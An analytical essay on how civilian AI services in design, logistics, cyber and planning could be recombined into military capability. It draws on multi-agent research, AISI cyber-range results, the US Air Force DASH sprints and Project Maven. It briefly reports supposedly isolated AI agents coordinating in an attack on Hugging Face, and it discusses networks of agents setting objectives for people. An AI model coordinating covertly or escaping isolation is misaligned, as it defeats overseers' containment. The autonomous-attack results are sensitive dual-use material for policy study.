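For the services above, which are 95% reliable, a lead of three votes raises the reliability of each step to about 99.985% and that of the 20-step chain to 99.7%, but it requires at least three attempts at every step. Meyerson and his colleagues completed the puzzle without any errors and found that fairly small models were good enough.

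The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers knew the steps in advance and each move has one correct answer, which makes votes easy to count. Votes are harder to count on a task like designing a bridge, where two good designs will differ in many details, and an orchestrator must also work out how to divide the job. Voting also fails if the models tend to give the same wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that long chains of steps can succeed when the work divides cleanly, as it does in some logistics and software tasks but not in much planning.

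### When several agents beat one

Splitting a task among agents is worthwhile only if the group does it better than one agent would. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In some teams the agents worked separately and pooled their answers. In others they debated as equals, reported to an orchestrator, or reported to an orchestrator while also communicating directly with each other. Every team was allowed the same amount of computation as the single agent, so it could not do better just by using more.

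The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each kind of task and the range of changes the four team structures produced relative to it.

| Task | Single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Routine office work | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
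| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

On average, using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by only −0.3%. Teams did better on finance tasks because the work divides naturally, so one agent can study regulation while another reads filings and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, the steps depend on one another. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. When a team did the task, its orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see, and only the third agent did useful work.

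Kim and his colleagues also found that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is their most robust result, and it held for 15 of 16 pairings of model and task in the software and command-line tests. Other patterns are weaker. Their full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance on cases not used to fit it, and some of its effects disappeared under stricter tests. The AI models they used, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind the best now available.

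If the 45% rule holds up, better models will reduce the value of joining agents on any given task, because one agent will increasingly be enough. Joining agents will still help on harder tasks that divide well. Writing an assessment from hundreds of documents resembles the financial test, so a state could gain a good deal by using a team of agents. Making a plan in which each decision limits the next resembles the Minecraft test, so a state might prefer one agent. The Minecraft comparison is loose, because a military plan is far larger than a recipe for a wall and may contain many parts that staff can work on separately.

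On the web-search task, Kim's group also varied the strength of the team members. In all three model families, teams with capable subordinates and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak subordinates and a capable orchestrator. This supports Drexler's view that a coordinator need not be as capable as its specialists, although the comparison covers only one kind of task. It would also mean that someone who wants to recombine civilian services would gain more from good services than from a good orchestrator.

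Depending on their structure, teams needed between 58% and 515% more computing than a single agent for the same performance, and a team with an orchestrator got about a third as many successes from each unit of text processed. Kim estimates that a team of six needs nearly three times as many exchanges between agents as a team of three. The best size varies with the work. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), where agents built web applications, the computing each agent used fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose. A state with plenty of data centres might use that much computing for an important task, so the extra computing limits how widely it could use teams more than whether it could use them at all.

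Part of the reason for the poor results is that information gets lost between agents. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let C be everything that a single agent can read, M the messages that agents write to one another on the basis of C, and Y the right answer. Then

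I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a document cannot contain more about the answer than the document did. In their experiments with three model families, on questions that require several facts in sequence, a single agent matched or beat teams with the same budget for reasoning, except when that budget was too small for any useful reasoning at all.

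The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of C. Real models overlook details in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams will catch up with a single agent when this happens or when the teams are allowed more computation. The theorem also covers only information that one agent already has, which matters more for joining services. A freight company's service may hold live data on trucks and a weather service may hold forecasts, and neither can read the other's files. Joining them gives the system more information than either service had, even if each message between them loses a little.

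### How errors spread

Kim and his colleagues measured an "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that worked separately and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator that checked their work. These numbers estimate, from the records of each run, how much extra work the agents' failures caused, not how many times more answers were wrong. Success fell from 47% for a single agent to 37% for the separate agents, so the failure rate rose from 53% to 63%, a factor of about 1.2.

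How far an error spreads depends on the kind of error as much as on the number of agents. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), researchers planted one error at the start of a chain of three to seven stages, run by Anthropic's Claude models, and counted how many later stages it corrupted. Contradictory results, contaminated context and actions taken too early corrupted every later stage at every chain length. The chain partly recovered from an unclear instruction, which in a seven-stage chain corrupted an average of 3.7 of the five stages it could have reached. A faulty tool call did not spread, because the agent redid the calculation without the tool. But the calculation was simple arithmetic, and an agent could not redo a satellite survey or a test of a physical part that way.

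Errors also become harder to notice as they pass from one agent to the next. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes chains in which a researcher agent passes text to an analyst, the analyst to a writer and the writer to a reviewer. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without its sources or any measure of confidence, and treats it as correct, so by the end an invented fact reads like all the others. The paper recommends checkpoints at well-chosen stages rather than trying to catch every error at the end. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) models the same problem mathematically. In its model, the damage depends on where the error enters, how the agents connect, and which agent's output the user takes as the result.

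Someone who hastily joins existing services would probably get the worst of these designs, because each service's interface would be built for ordinary customers, who want an answer and rarely its full history. To pass sources and confidence levels along the chain, an engineer would have to change the services or build a layer around them, which takes longer than connecting their outputs.

### General capability from coordinated agents

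Drexler regards an integrated collection of services that can keep adding new ones as a general intelligence, whether or not it acts as one agent. Tomašev and his co-authors, who cite him as a forerunner, consider how such a system could arise without anyone planning it. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general capability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so firms would buy cheaper specialised agents and use software to direct work among them. The network could improve gradually as it gained new skills, or suddenly when someone introduced better software for directing the work. People could also remain in the network as suppliers of narrow skills or physical work, while the agents set the objectives.

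They expect such a system to be hard to recognise, because developers can test a single model but there is no obvious point at which a network forms. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another in the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

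The hypothesis concerns a possible future, and experiments give it mixed support. Tomašev's group expects collective ability to grow with the number of agents and their interactions, given enough computing, because agents can exchange messages quickly and need little bureaucracy. Kim's group found that communication grew faster than team size and that, with total computing fixed, teams of more than three or four agents had little left for reasoning. Both can be right if computing is abundant and the agents bring different tools and data. Agents in a real economy would have different tools, but Kim's all had the same ones, so the tests leave out one of the main reasons to expect a patchwork to work.

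The recomposition objection does not depend on patchwork AGI, because a state could join six services into a useful military planning system without coming close to general intelligence. If the patchwork AGI hypothesis is right, though, general capability could emerge from commercial activity in a country whose government had promised not to build a single unified agent, and the government might not notice at once.

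### One general model behind many services

Many AI services sold in 2026 run on the same general model, whereas Drexler's tiles suggest separate systems that someone must connect. A legal assistant, a programming tool and a travel planner may be separate products already joined through a shared model, differing only in their instructions, data, available tools and perhaps some additional training.

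Services built on one model should be easier to join in some respects, because they can exchange ordinary text and the model can often write the adapters. For some combinations, an operator can skip the joining and give the whole job to the model directly. Tran and Kiela's results suggest that this may work better than passing messages between services. Giving the model the whole job also brings the system closer to the single agent that the services were supposed to replace.

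The saving is smaller where the value of a service lies outside the model. Suppose an engineer wants to join 20 services, that each needs 10 days of work on adapters and 15 on access to data and tools, and that testing the whole takes 200 days. The total is

20 × (10 + 15) + 200 = 700 days

If a shared model cuts the work on adapters from 10 days to one, the total falls to 520 days, a saving of about a quarter. If one company also runs all 20 services already, so that access takes two days instead of 15, the total falls to 260 days. These figures are invented, but they show that common ownership of data and tools can matter more than a common model. A translation service consists mostly of its model, so an operator can turn it to new uses almost at once. A freight service depends on contracts, sensors and records of particular roads and warehouses, and a general model supplies none of these.

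Testing might become harder, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model bet against one another on questions with two possible answers. The errors of any two copies had a correlation, ρ, of about 0.70. They estimated the number of truly independent forecasters as

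N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which for ten copies gives about 1.4. Adding copies hardly helps, since the figure can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. Mixing models from different families lowered the correlation to about 0.40 and raised the number of independent forecasters to about 2.2. The researchers traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. They tested only two-choice questions and models much smaller than the leading ones.

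Buying from several companies may help less than this suggests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions were strongly correlated (0.74 to 0.82). Some of that correlation may come from questions whose answers were in the models' training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that the amount of excess agreement depends on how independent models are assumed to behave and on which models and questions are compared. For example, a set of very hard questions can make almost any models look alike.

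None of these experiments tested a checker in a chain of services, but the worked example illustrates the possible effect. A checker that runs on the same model as the services might catch 40% of failures instead of 80%, which would cut the success rate of the 20-step chain from 79% to 53%. If the retry also repeated half of the original mistakes, the success rate would fall to 44%, not much better than with no checker. Engineers can avoid some of this loss by using checks that do not rely on a language model, such as a physics simulation or a rule that cargo must not exceed a truck's capacity. Such checks exist for many design and logistics tasks but for few questions of strategy.

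The shared model makes it harder for a rival to judge a programme service by service, because an improvement to the model may strengthen all of the services at once, including any that inspectors have already examined. Whoever controls the model can also cut off an unwelcome use at a single point, but only while that party runs it. Once a state has its own copy, or can download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can obtain and run, it can combine services without asking the developer.

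## What civilian design, logistics, cyber and planning services give a military

Civilian services perform part of most military functions. Even a state that can combine them without anyone's permission must find the rest elsewhere, mainly secret data about both sides' forces, tests against people trying to make the system fail, equipment, legal authority to act, and trained staff. How much is missing varies widely between services. A cyber service is nearly usable as it is, while a design service produces a file that factories must still turn into an object.

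### Design

Civilian engineers use AI to propose shapes for parts, predict how a structure will behave under load, search for new materials and check drawings for mistakes. The same physics applies to military designs, since air flows over an airliner's wing and a fighter's wing by the same laws. An engineer who uses these services for military work therefore changes the requirements but keeps most of the design process.

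*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gives examples of how large the gains from AI can be. FourCastNet's developers report that the AI weather model runs up to 45,000 times as fast as conventional simulation, a speedup that faster hardware alone would not have delivered until about 2045. Another AI system predicted nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds. Older methods, which found about 2,500 a year, would have taken about 160 years to find as many.

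They treat weather as representative of the simulations behind much modern weaponry, so the weather example is close to military design. But both results date from about 2023, and a chemist must still make a predicted compound and test whether it is useful. As of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they add that other countries would keep one secret.

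They also make an economic argument. Six experts who each earn $20,000 a month might produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code, at a cost of $1.44 million. An AI system can generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars, or 30 cents each at $300 per thousand. At that price, the AI system is more cost-effective even if each of its attempts is nearly five million times less likely to succeed than the team's idea.

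This works because a computer can check a code-breaking method for almost nothing, and Generous and his co-authors limit the argument to problems that are cheap to check. If the idea is for a physical part, and building and testing one version costs $100,000, the team's idea costs $1.54 million and the machine's about $100,000. The machine's cost advantage then falls from a factor of nearly five million to about 15. Good simulations can replace some of the tests, but engineers must first compare a simulation with real measurements, and governments keep many of the measurements for weapons secret.

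Before an army can use a tested prototype, someone must find suppliers, set up production, train workers to make the thousandth copy as good as the first, and check that the weapon survives rough handling by tired people. Civilian manufacturing services can help by inspecting parts with cameras and scheduling machines, so a country with a strong car or aircraft industry already has more of what it needs than one that only licenses the design software. But civilian firms lack information about military requirements, such as what an opponent's sensors can detect. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to existing American warheads typically take a decade.

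There is little measured evidence of what AI design services give a military. No published trial appears to compare weapons that engineers designed with AI against weapons they designed without it. The large recorded gains are in calculation, which is only part of design work.

### Logistics

A container port shows how a civilian logistics service could change hands. The port's scheduling service receives the expected arrival times of ships, their cargo and the number of free berths and cranes, and it works out which ship to unload when. Many such services try to minimise the total cost of delay:

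total cost = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + …

C is the hour at which the port finishes with a ship, w is the cost of each hour of delay to that ship, and p is the number of hours it takes to unload. If several ships are waiting for one berth, unloading them in order from the highest w ÷ p to the lowest minimizes the total cost of delay.

Suppose ship A takes 4 hours to unload and costs $8,000 for each hour of delay, ship B takes 2 hours and costs $6,000 an hour, and ship C takes 3 hours and costs $3,000 an hour. Dividing each ship's hourly delay cost by its unloading time gives 2,000, 3,000 and 1,000, so the port unloads B, then A, then C.

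Suppose an army wants to use the service to supply a brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers. The ships become truck convoys and the berth becomes an unloading point. Convoy A carries fuel, B carries food and C carries medical supplies. The same formula works without any change to the code. But the charges for delay no longer apply, and only someone who understands the brigade's situation can choose the weights that replace them. If the commander decides that medical supplies matter most and gives C a weight of 12, against 8 for fuel and 6 for food, the ratios become 2 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, and the order changes to C, B, A.

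| Part of the service | In the port | For the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling method | Minimises the weighted cost of delay | Unchanged |
| Arrival data | Ships broadcast their positions | Convoys hide theirs, so the data travel on secret networks |
| Weights | Contracts and delay charges | The commander's priorities, which may change within hours |
| Causes of disruption | Weather, breakdowns, strikes | The same, and an opponent who adapts |
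| Equipment and people | Berths, cranes, dockers | Trucks, forklifts, drivers who can work under threat |
| Authority | Commercial contracts | Orders, permission to cross borders, power to take over private vehicles |

Of the changes between civilian and military planning, the presence of an opponent causes the most trouble. A port can plan around averages because it can recover on a good day the money it loses on a bad one. A surplus of fuel on Friday doesn't help a brigade that ran out on Tuesday, so its planners care about the chance of having enough every day.

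Suppose the brigade needs 20 truckloads a day. If each truck has a 95% chance of arriving, independently of the others, the planners need to send 23 trucks for at least a 95% chance that 20 arrive. If damaged roads and attacks cut each truck's chance to 80%, they need to send 29. If the trucks travel together and either all arrive or all fail, the chance that the brigade gets its supplies stays at 80% however many extra trucks they send.

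An engineer could add this arithmetic to the port's service in an afternoon. The 80% is harder to get right, because it depends on what the opponent does and changes when the opponent learns. A commercial optimiser also tends to return the same cheapest route every day, which suits a supermarket but helps anyone watching the road. The engineers would have to make the service vary its answers and test it against people who play the opponent, which few civilian customers pay for.

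Even a rough converted scheduler would still save staff time. An army operating in its own country could use most of a civilian freight service as it is, since the roads, warehouses and many of the drivers are the same. No published trial appears to compare a converted commercial scheduler with a military supply staff, so any estimate of the gain is a guess.

The marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for sailors to work out their longitude, offers some support for the idea that a commercial tool can extend an armed force's reach. Its makers built it for merchant shipping, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026, *AI and International Security*). Only states that already had warships gained this reach.

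### Cyber operations

Companies use AI cyber services to look for flaws in their own networks before criminals find them. Finding flaws takes the same skill whoever owns the network, so cyber services carry over to military use more completely than design or logistics services do. The best measurements are also for cyber services, and come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models.

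AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on an imaginary company's network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a general model from Anthropic, became the first model to complete all 32 steps.

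AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the following month a newer version of the same model also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, built around industrial equipment. By December AISI had a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it.

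| Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None in 10 attempts (average 16 of 32 steps) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (average 22 of 32 steps) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
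| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

If one ignores the model's ability to go back and correct itself, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts at a 32-step attack corresponds to about 96% reliability per step, and succeeding in 6 of 10 corresponds to about 98%. A gain of about two percentage points per step between two versions of the same model therefore doubled the rate of complete attacks.

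All the models in the table are general models that people also use to write code and summarise documents. For Zero Energy, AISI received the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers could not have repeated the result. A government that trained its own model would face only the safeguards it chose to install.

The cost is also low. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released only months earlier, took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

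Countries without a leading AI company can get some of this from open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 shorter cyber tasks. They matched closed models from four to five months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months in 2025. They were further behind on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which never completed the attack in AISI's tests, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI cautions that the narrower lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

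These tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. In The Last Ones, the model begins inside an undefended network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Zero Energy has automated protection on each computer, but no security staff. A setup mistake also let the models reach its protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no passwords. The network was small, had no real users and kept everything on its own premises, which few companies now do. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

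An attacker would therefore have to find a way in and avoid or outrun whoever is watching. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's researchers on this point. An armed force needs more than a criminal does. It may want to stay hidden for months and act when it suits its other operations. It also needs to know what will happen when a particular system fails, including whether the failure will spread to hospitals or neutral countries, and this takes intelligence about the target that a general model does not have. Political leaders must also authorise the attack, since another government may treat it as an act of war.

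Yet almost all of these missing inputs are information or permission, which require no factory, and a state with a competent intelligence service already collects the information. A rival is therefore right to count another country's general AI models as part of that country's cyber capability now, before any conversion.

### Planning

A civilian planning service takes a goal and limits, such as a budget and deadline, and proposes ways to reach the goal. Military staffs do something similar when they write courses of action, which are alternative sequences of steps for carrying out a commander's orders. In 2025 the US Air Force used three experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to measure how well AI does this.

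The first DASH sprint ran for two weeks in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The second had the clearest design. Six company software teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build a service for a single decision, according to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The developers watched crews make that decision unaided, wrote software to help them and revised it with their advice. The Air Force then compared crews working with and without the software on speed, number of options and quality.

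Most of the results come from Henley, who writes for an Air Force public affairs office, and from generals and colonels who spoke to reporters. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) covers the first two experiments, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) covers the third.

| Experiment | Decision | People alone | With AI | Quality |
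|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible against a target | Not given | About 7 times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which available system suits a target best | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which full course of action to take | About 19 minutes; 48% of options valid | Under 1 minute | 97% valid for the best tool |

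The size of the speedup depends on what the Air Force counted. Breaking Defense calculated from the second experiment's figures that AI wrote each option about 400 times faster than people did. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, gave a figure of 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The larger number compares a computer's running time with a person's thinking time, while the smaller one may include the time a crew takes to read a recommendation and act on it.

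Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each option would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and at that rate about 90 of every 300 options would be wrong. Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised the valid share above 90%.

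The software ranked its options so that nobody had to read them all, but a ranking helps only if options with mistakes do not end up near the top. The general who briefed reporters said the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. An inexperienced officer might miss them, so a military that adopted these services would still need experienced staff, at least for a while.

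AI appeared to plan better than people in the third experiment, with 97% of options valid against 48%, but the comparison favoured the software in several ways. The Air Force reported the best tool's score, not the average of all seven. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the crews had one hour to solve unfamiliar problems spanning air, sea, space and cyberspace, and that the organisers deliberately kept them under stress. Most of the crews had trained only for air operations. People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing, and under pressure the people forgot some of it.

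The winning company's staff had also put all the data into one consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative parts so that the software could use them. The organisers replaced secret performance data with unclassified approximations, because approval to use new software on secret networks can take months. People simulated the weather by hand. Ohlund judged that none of the tools was ready for operational use and described writing courses of action as one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

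Even so, commercial developers built these tools in two weeks, and the tools matched or beat military staff on a narrow task. The civilian skills of generating options, tracking limits and comparing options therefore carry over well to military planning. The military supplied the problems, the performance data, the commander's aims and the experienced crews who sat with the developers. One captain said the crews' advice had helped to "teach the vendors to speak the language".

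In May 2026 the Air Force connected the services from all three experiments. *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* (Henley) describes an orchestrator, built by an Air Force laboratory, that let competing companies' services exchange data through a common interface. One service identified possible actions, another matched systems to them and a third wrote the courses of action. This is an example of composition in a military setting. A captain who took part said his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time.

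Ohlund's remark is one person's impression, given to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* while the Air Force was still analysing the data. He also pointed out that an officer who manages air battles has no authority to order action in space or cyberspace, and can only prepare options for a general who does. A faster service shortens that preparation, but the officer must still wait for the general's decision.

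### Where the scarce capability lies

In design, logistics and planning, civilian services do a useful part of the job and the armed force supplies much of the rest. According to two well-known articles on military technology, the armed force's contribution is the scarce part.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that it is harder for rising states to copy the weapons of leading ones than it used to be. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleships within a few years, largely with skills its civilian industry already had. A century later, China had far more access to foreign technology, but by 2019 its stealth fighter still fell short of American ones, especially in its engines.

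They argue that the difference is complexity. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, and one of the 2010s has about 300,000. Each part affects others through its weight, its heat or the radar waves it reflects, so the most valuable knowledge is how the parts behave together. Teams gain that knowledge by building and testing aircraft over many years, and little of it appears in a blueprint. On this view, an AI design service, like a stolen blueprint, would be useful to experienced manufacturers and nearly useless to anyone else.

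Their argument covers only the most advanced weapons, but a neighbour might fear thousands of simple ones just as much. It is also about catching up with the leader, while many of the states that most worry their rivals are already leaders. An American or Chinese design service would go to manufacturers who already have the experience.

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) applies an economic argument to AI. When one input becomes cheap, the inputs used alongside it become more valuable, as cheap coffee raises the demand for milk. AI lowers the cost of prediction, in the broad sense of filling in missing information from what is known, so good data and sound judgement become more valuable. Judgement here means deciding which outcomes matter and how much.

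Companies often have good data and clear aims, because they can learn from millions of similar sales and want to make money. Armed forces often lack both, because wars are rare and differ from one another, opponents hide and deceive, and commanders disagree about aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to do well in routine administration and supply, where the data are good and the aims are clear, and badly in strategy. They also expect opponents to attack the data and confuse the judgement. The port example fits their account closely, because the service supplied the formula for ordering convoys, but the army had to supply the weights and the chance of arrival.

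Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, made a similar point about organisations. He told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mostly on how well institutions absorb it, and compared an institution that cannot do so to someone sitting at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

If this is right, a civilian service is worth most to a state that already has the other inputs. An army with 29 trucks gains nothing from a scheduler that could handle 500. A small country with excellent AI services and a weak military would remain weak for some time, and its neighbours would have little reason to worry. Large military powers already have the trucks, the secret data and the staff, and lack only better ways to use them. Rivals therefore have most reason to fear civilian AI programmes in the countries that are already the most dangerous to them. These are also the countries whose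 programmes the reassurance claim is supposed to make less alarming.

The reply to both articles is that AI may itself do much of the joining and adapting. Much of what the armed forces had to add in the DASH experiments was office work, such as putting data into one format, rewriting documents and connecting software, and a language model can already do some of it. At a later sprint, reported in ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, a manager at the laboratory that built the Air Force's orchestrator said that the orchestrator "significantly decreases integration bottlenecks", though he was judging his own organisation's product. In Zero Energy, the models invented techniques and built or repaired their own tools when they met an unfamiliar problem.

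The reply challenges Gilli and Gilli's argument more than Goldfarb and Lindsay's. Gilli and Gilli describe knowledge of how parts interact, which good AI engineers could in principle acquire through simulation and testing. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe facts that the opponent conceals and aims that people dispute, and better engineering does not reveal those facts or settle those disputes. Their point about data has weakened, however, because they wrote before general language models were in wide use, when a system typically needed thousands of examples of its task. The best tool in the third DASH experiment worked from 20 pages of briefing, though those pages included the commander's aims, so people still provided the judgement.

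How far AI can automate the work of joining services together depends largely on how much time and material it takes to check the results. Software that connects two databases passes or fails its tests within seconds, so an AI engineer can try again a thousand times. Each attempt at a new engine uses metal, fuel and time on a test stand. Almost all cyber work is easy to check. Planning is only partly so, because a computer can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel for a route, but only an opponent can show whether the plan would have worked.

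## Military systems already assembled from commercial parts

It is still uncertain how much of the integration AI can do by itself, but armed forces have been combining commercial software with their own data for at least fifteen years and have used some of the resulting systems in war. The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, which American commanders use to follow battles, pick targets and order strikes. Its builders started with narrow image-recognition tools and later added general language models, so it contains both kinds of component that a state might recombine.

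### A commercial data platform in Afghanistan

Early in the war in Afghanistan, American officers listed al-Qaeda targets in Excel and used PowerPoint to diagram the connections between people. In 2011 Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, helped American forces there start using a data platform from Palantir, whose software combines information from many sources. The forces supplied the records, which included fingerprints and weather patterns that might be related to how the Taliban made bombs. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the platform had 250 users within eight weeks. The combined records showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

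The gain in 2011 came from putting existing records side by side, since AI entered Cukor's work only some years later. An army that already had the data needed only weeks to start using a commercial product on it. The evidence that the platform was popular comes partly from Cukor's own recollection, and he later ran the larger project that became Maven.

### How the Maven Smart System came together

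The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, with Cukor in charge, to apply AI to drone video. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching the video, and much of it still went unwatched. The engineers guessed that image-recognition models could search it. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called that guess correct but insufficient, because an analyst with excellent models still had to transfer the results between eight disconnected screens (Stanley, 2026).

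Companies supplied most of the parts. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors for *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). She counted at least 21 private software and AI companies, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. They included Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, IBM, the satellite company Maxar, and smaller firms such as Clarifai and CrowdAI. Just under half had fewer than 500 employees.

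The contractor ECS Federal did much of the systems integration, the work of making separate parts function as one system. It recruited companies, dropped those that did not help and sometimes gave two of them the same task to see which did better. Palantir became Maven's main industrial partner after Google withdrew in 2018 under pressure from its employees. It supplied the screens and the software that moves a task from one person to the next. The 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, tested each version in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

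The military added much that no company sold, including feeds from its own sensors, the procedure by which officers approve a strike, and rules about which users may see which data. ECS adapted a secure network built for earlier operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya so that new firms could join quickly. Another company tested the software continuously, and engineers from the suppliers sat beside soldiers during exercises and went abroad with them. Probasco concludes that building the system was perhaps more an organisational feat than a technical one.

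The work took years, although companies and soldiers developed, tested and revised the system in 90-day cycles. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System* dates the system's start to the first Scarlet Dragon exercise in late 2020, three years after Project Maven began, and Probasco finished her interviews more than three years after that exercise. People spent some of that time working out what the system was for. The project began as a tool for intelligence analysts and became one for artillery, which upset people in the intelligence community who had other plans for the money. Soldiers were sceptical at first, and they later learned to switch off an algorithm when its accuracy fell, for example because the weather had changed.

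Once the connections existed, additions came much faster. Stanley says the CDAO, the Pentagon office he heads, met some requests for commercial data in under 24 hours during the 2026 war with Iran. The office also opened an official route for other vendors to connect their tools to Maven's data. A rival that watched the first five years might therefore have overestimated how long the next change would take.

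### What Maven achieved

Analysts gained mostly from no longer gathering data by hand. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Cukor recalls that people spent about 3% of their time analysing data and 97% collecting it. If software removed 90% of the collecting, the same work would take 3 + 9.7 = 12.7% of the original time, so each person could do almost eight times as much without any improvement in the analysis itself. By 2024, the Middle East command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources.

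Officials, researchers and suppliers have given various figures for the overall gain. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports one that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gave in a television interview.

| Who gives the figure | With Maven | Before, or without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probasco | About 20 people in a targeting cell | More than 2,000 in the Iraq war that began in 2003 |
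| CSIS | More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran | About a tenth as many |
| Stanley | Hours to coordinate targeting in the Middle East | Weeks |
| Sankar | One person plans 1,000 strikes in four hours | 50 people needed two weeks |

These figures measure different things. Probasco compares staff size, which falls by a factor of about 100. Sankar, speaking as a supplier, gave figures that imply a roughly 1,000-fold reduction in labor hours, from 4,000 (50 people working 80 hours each) to four.

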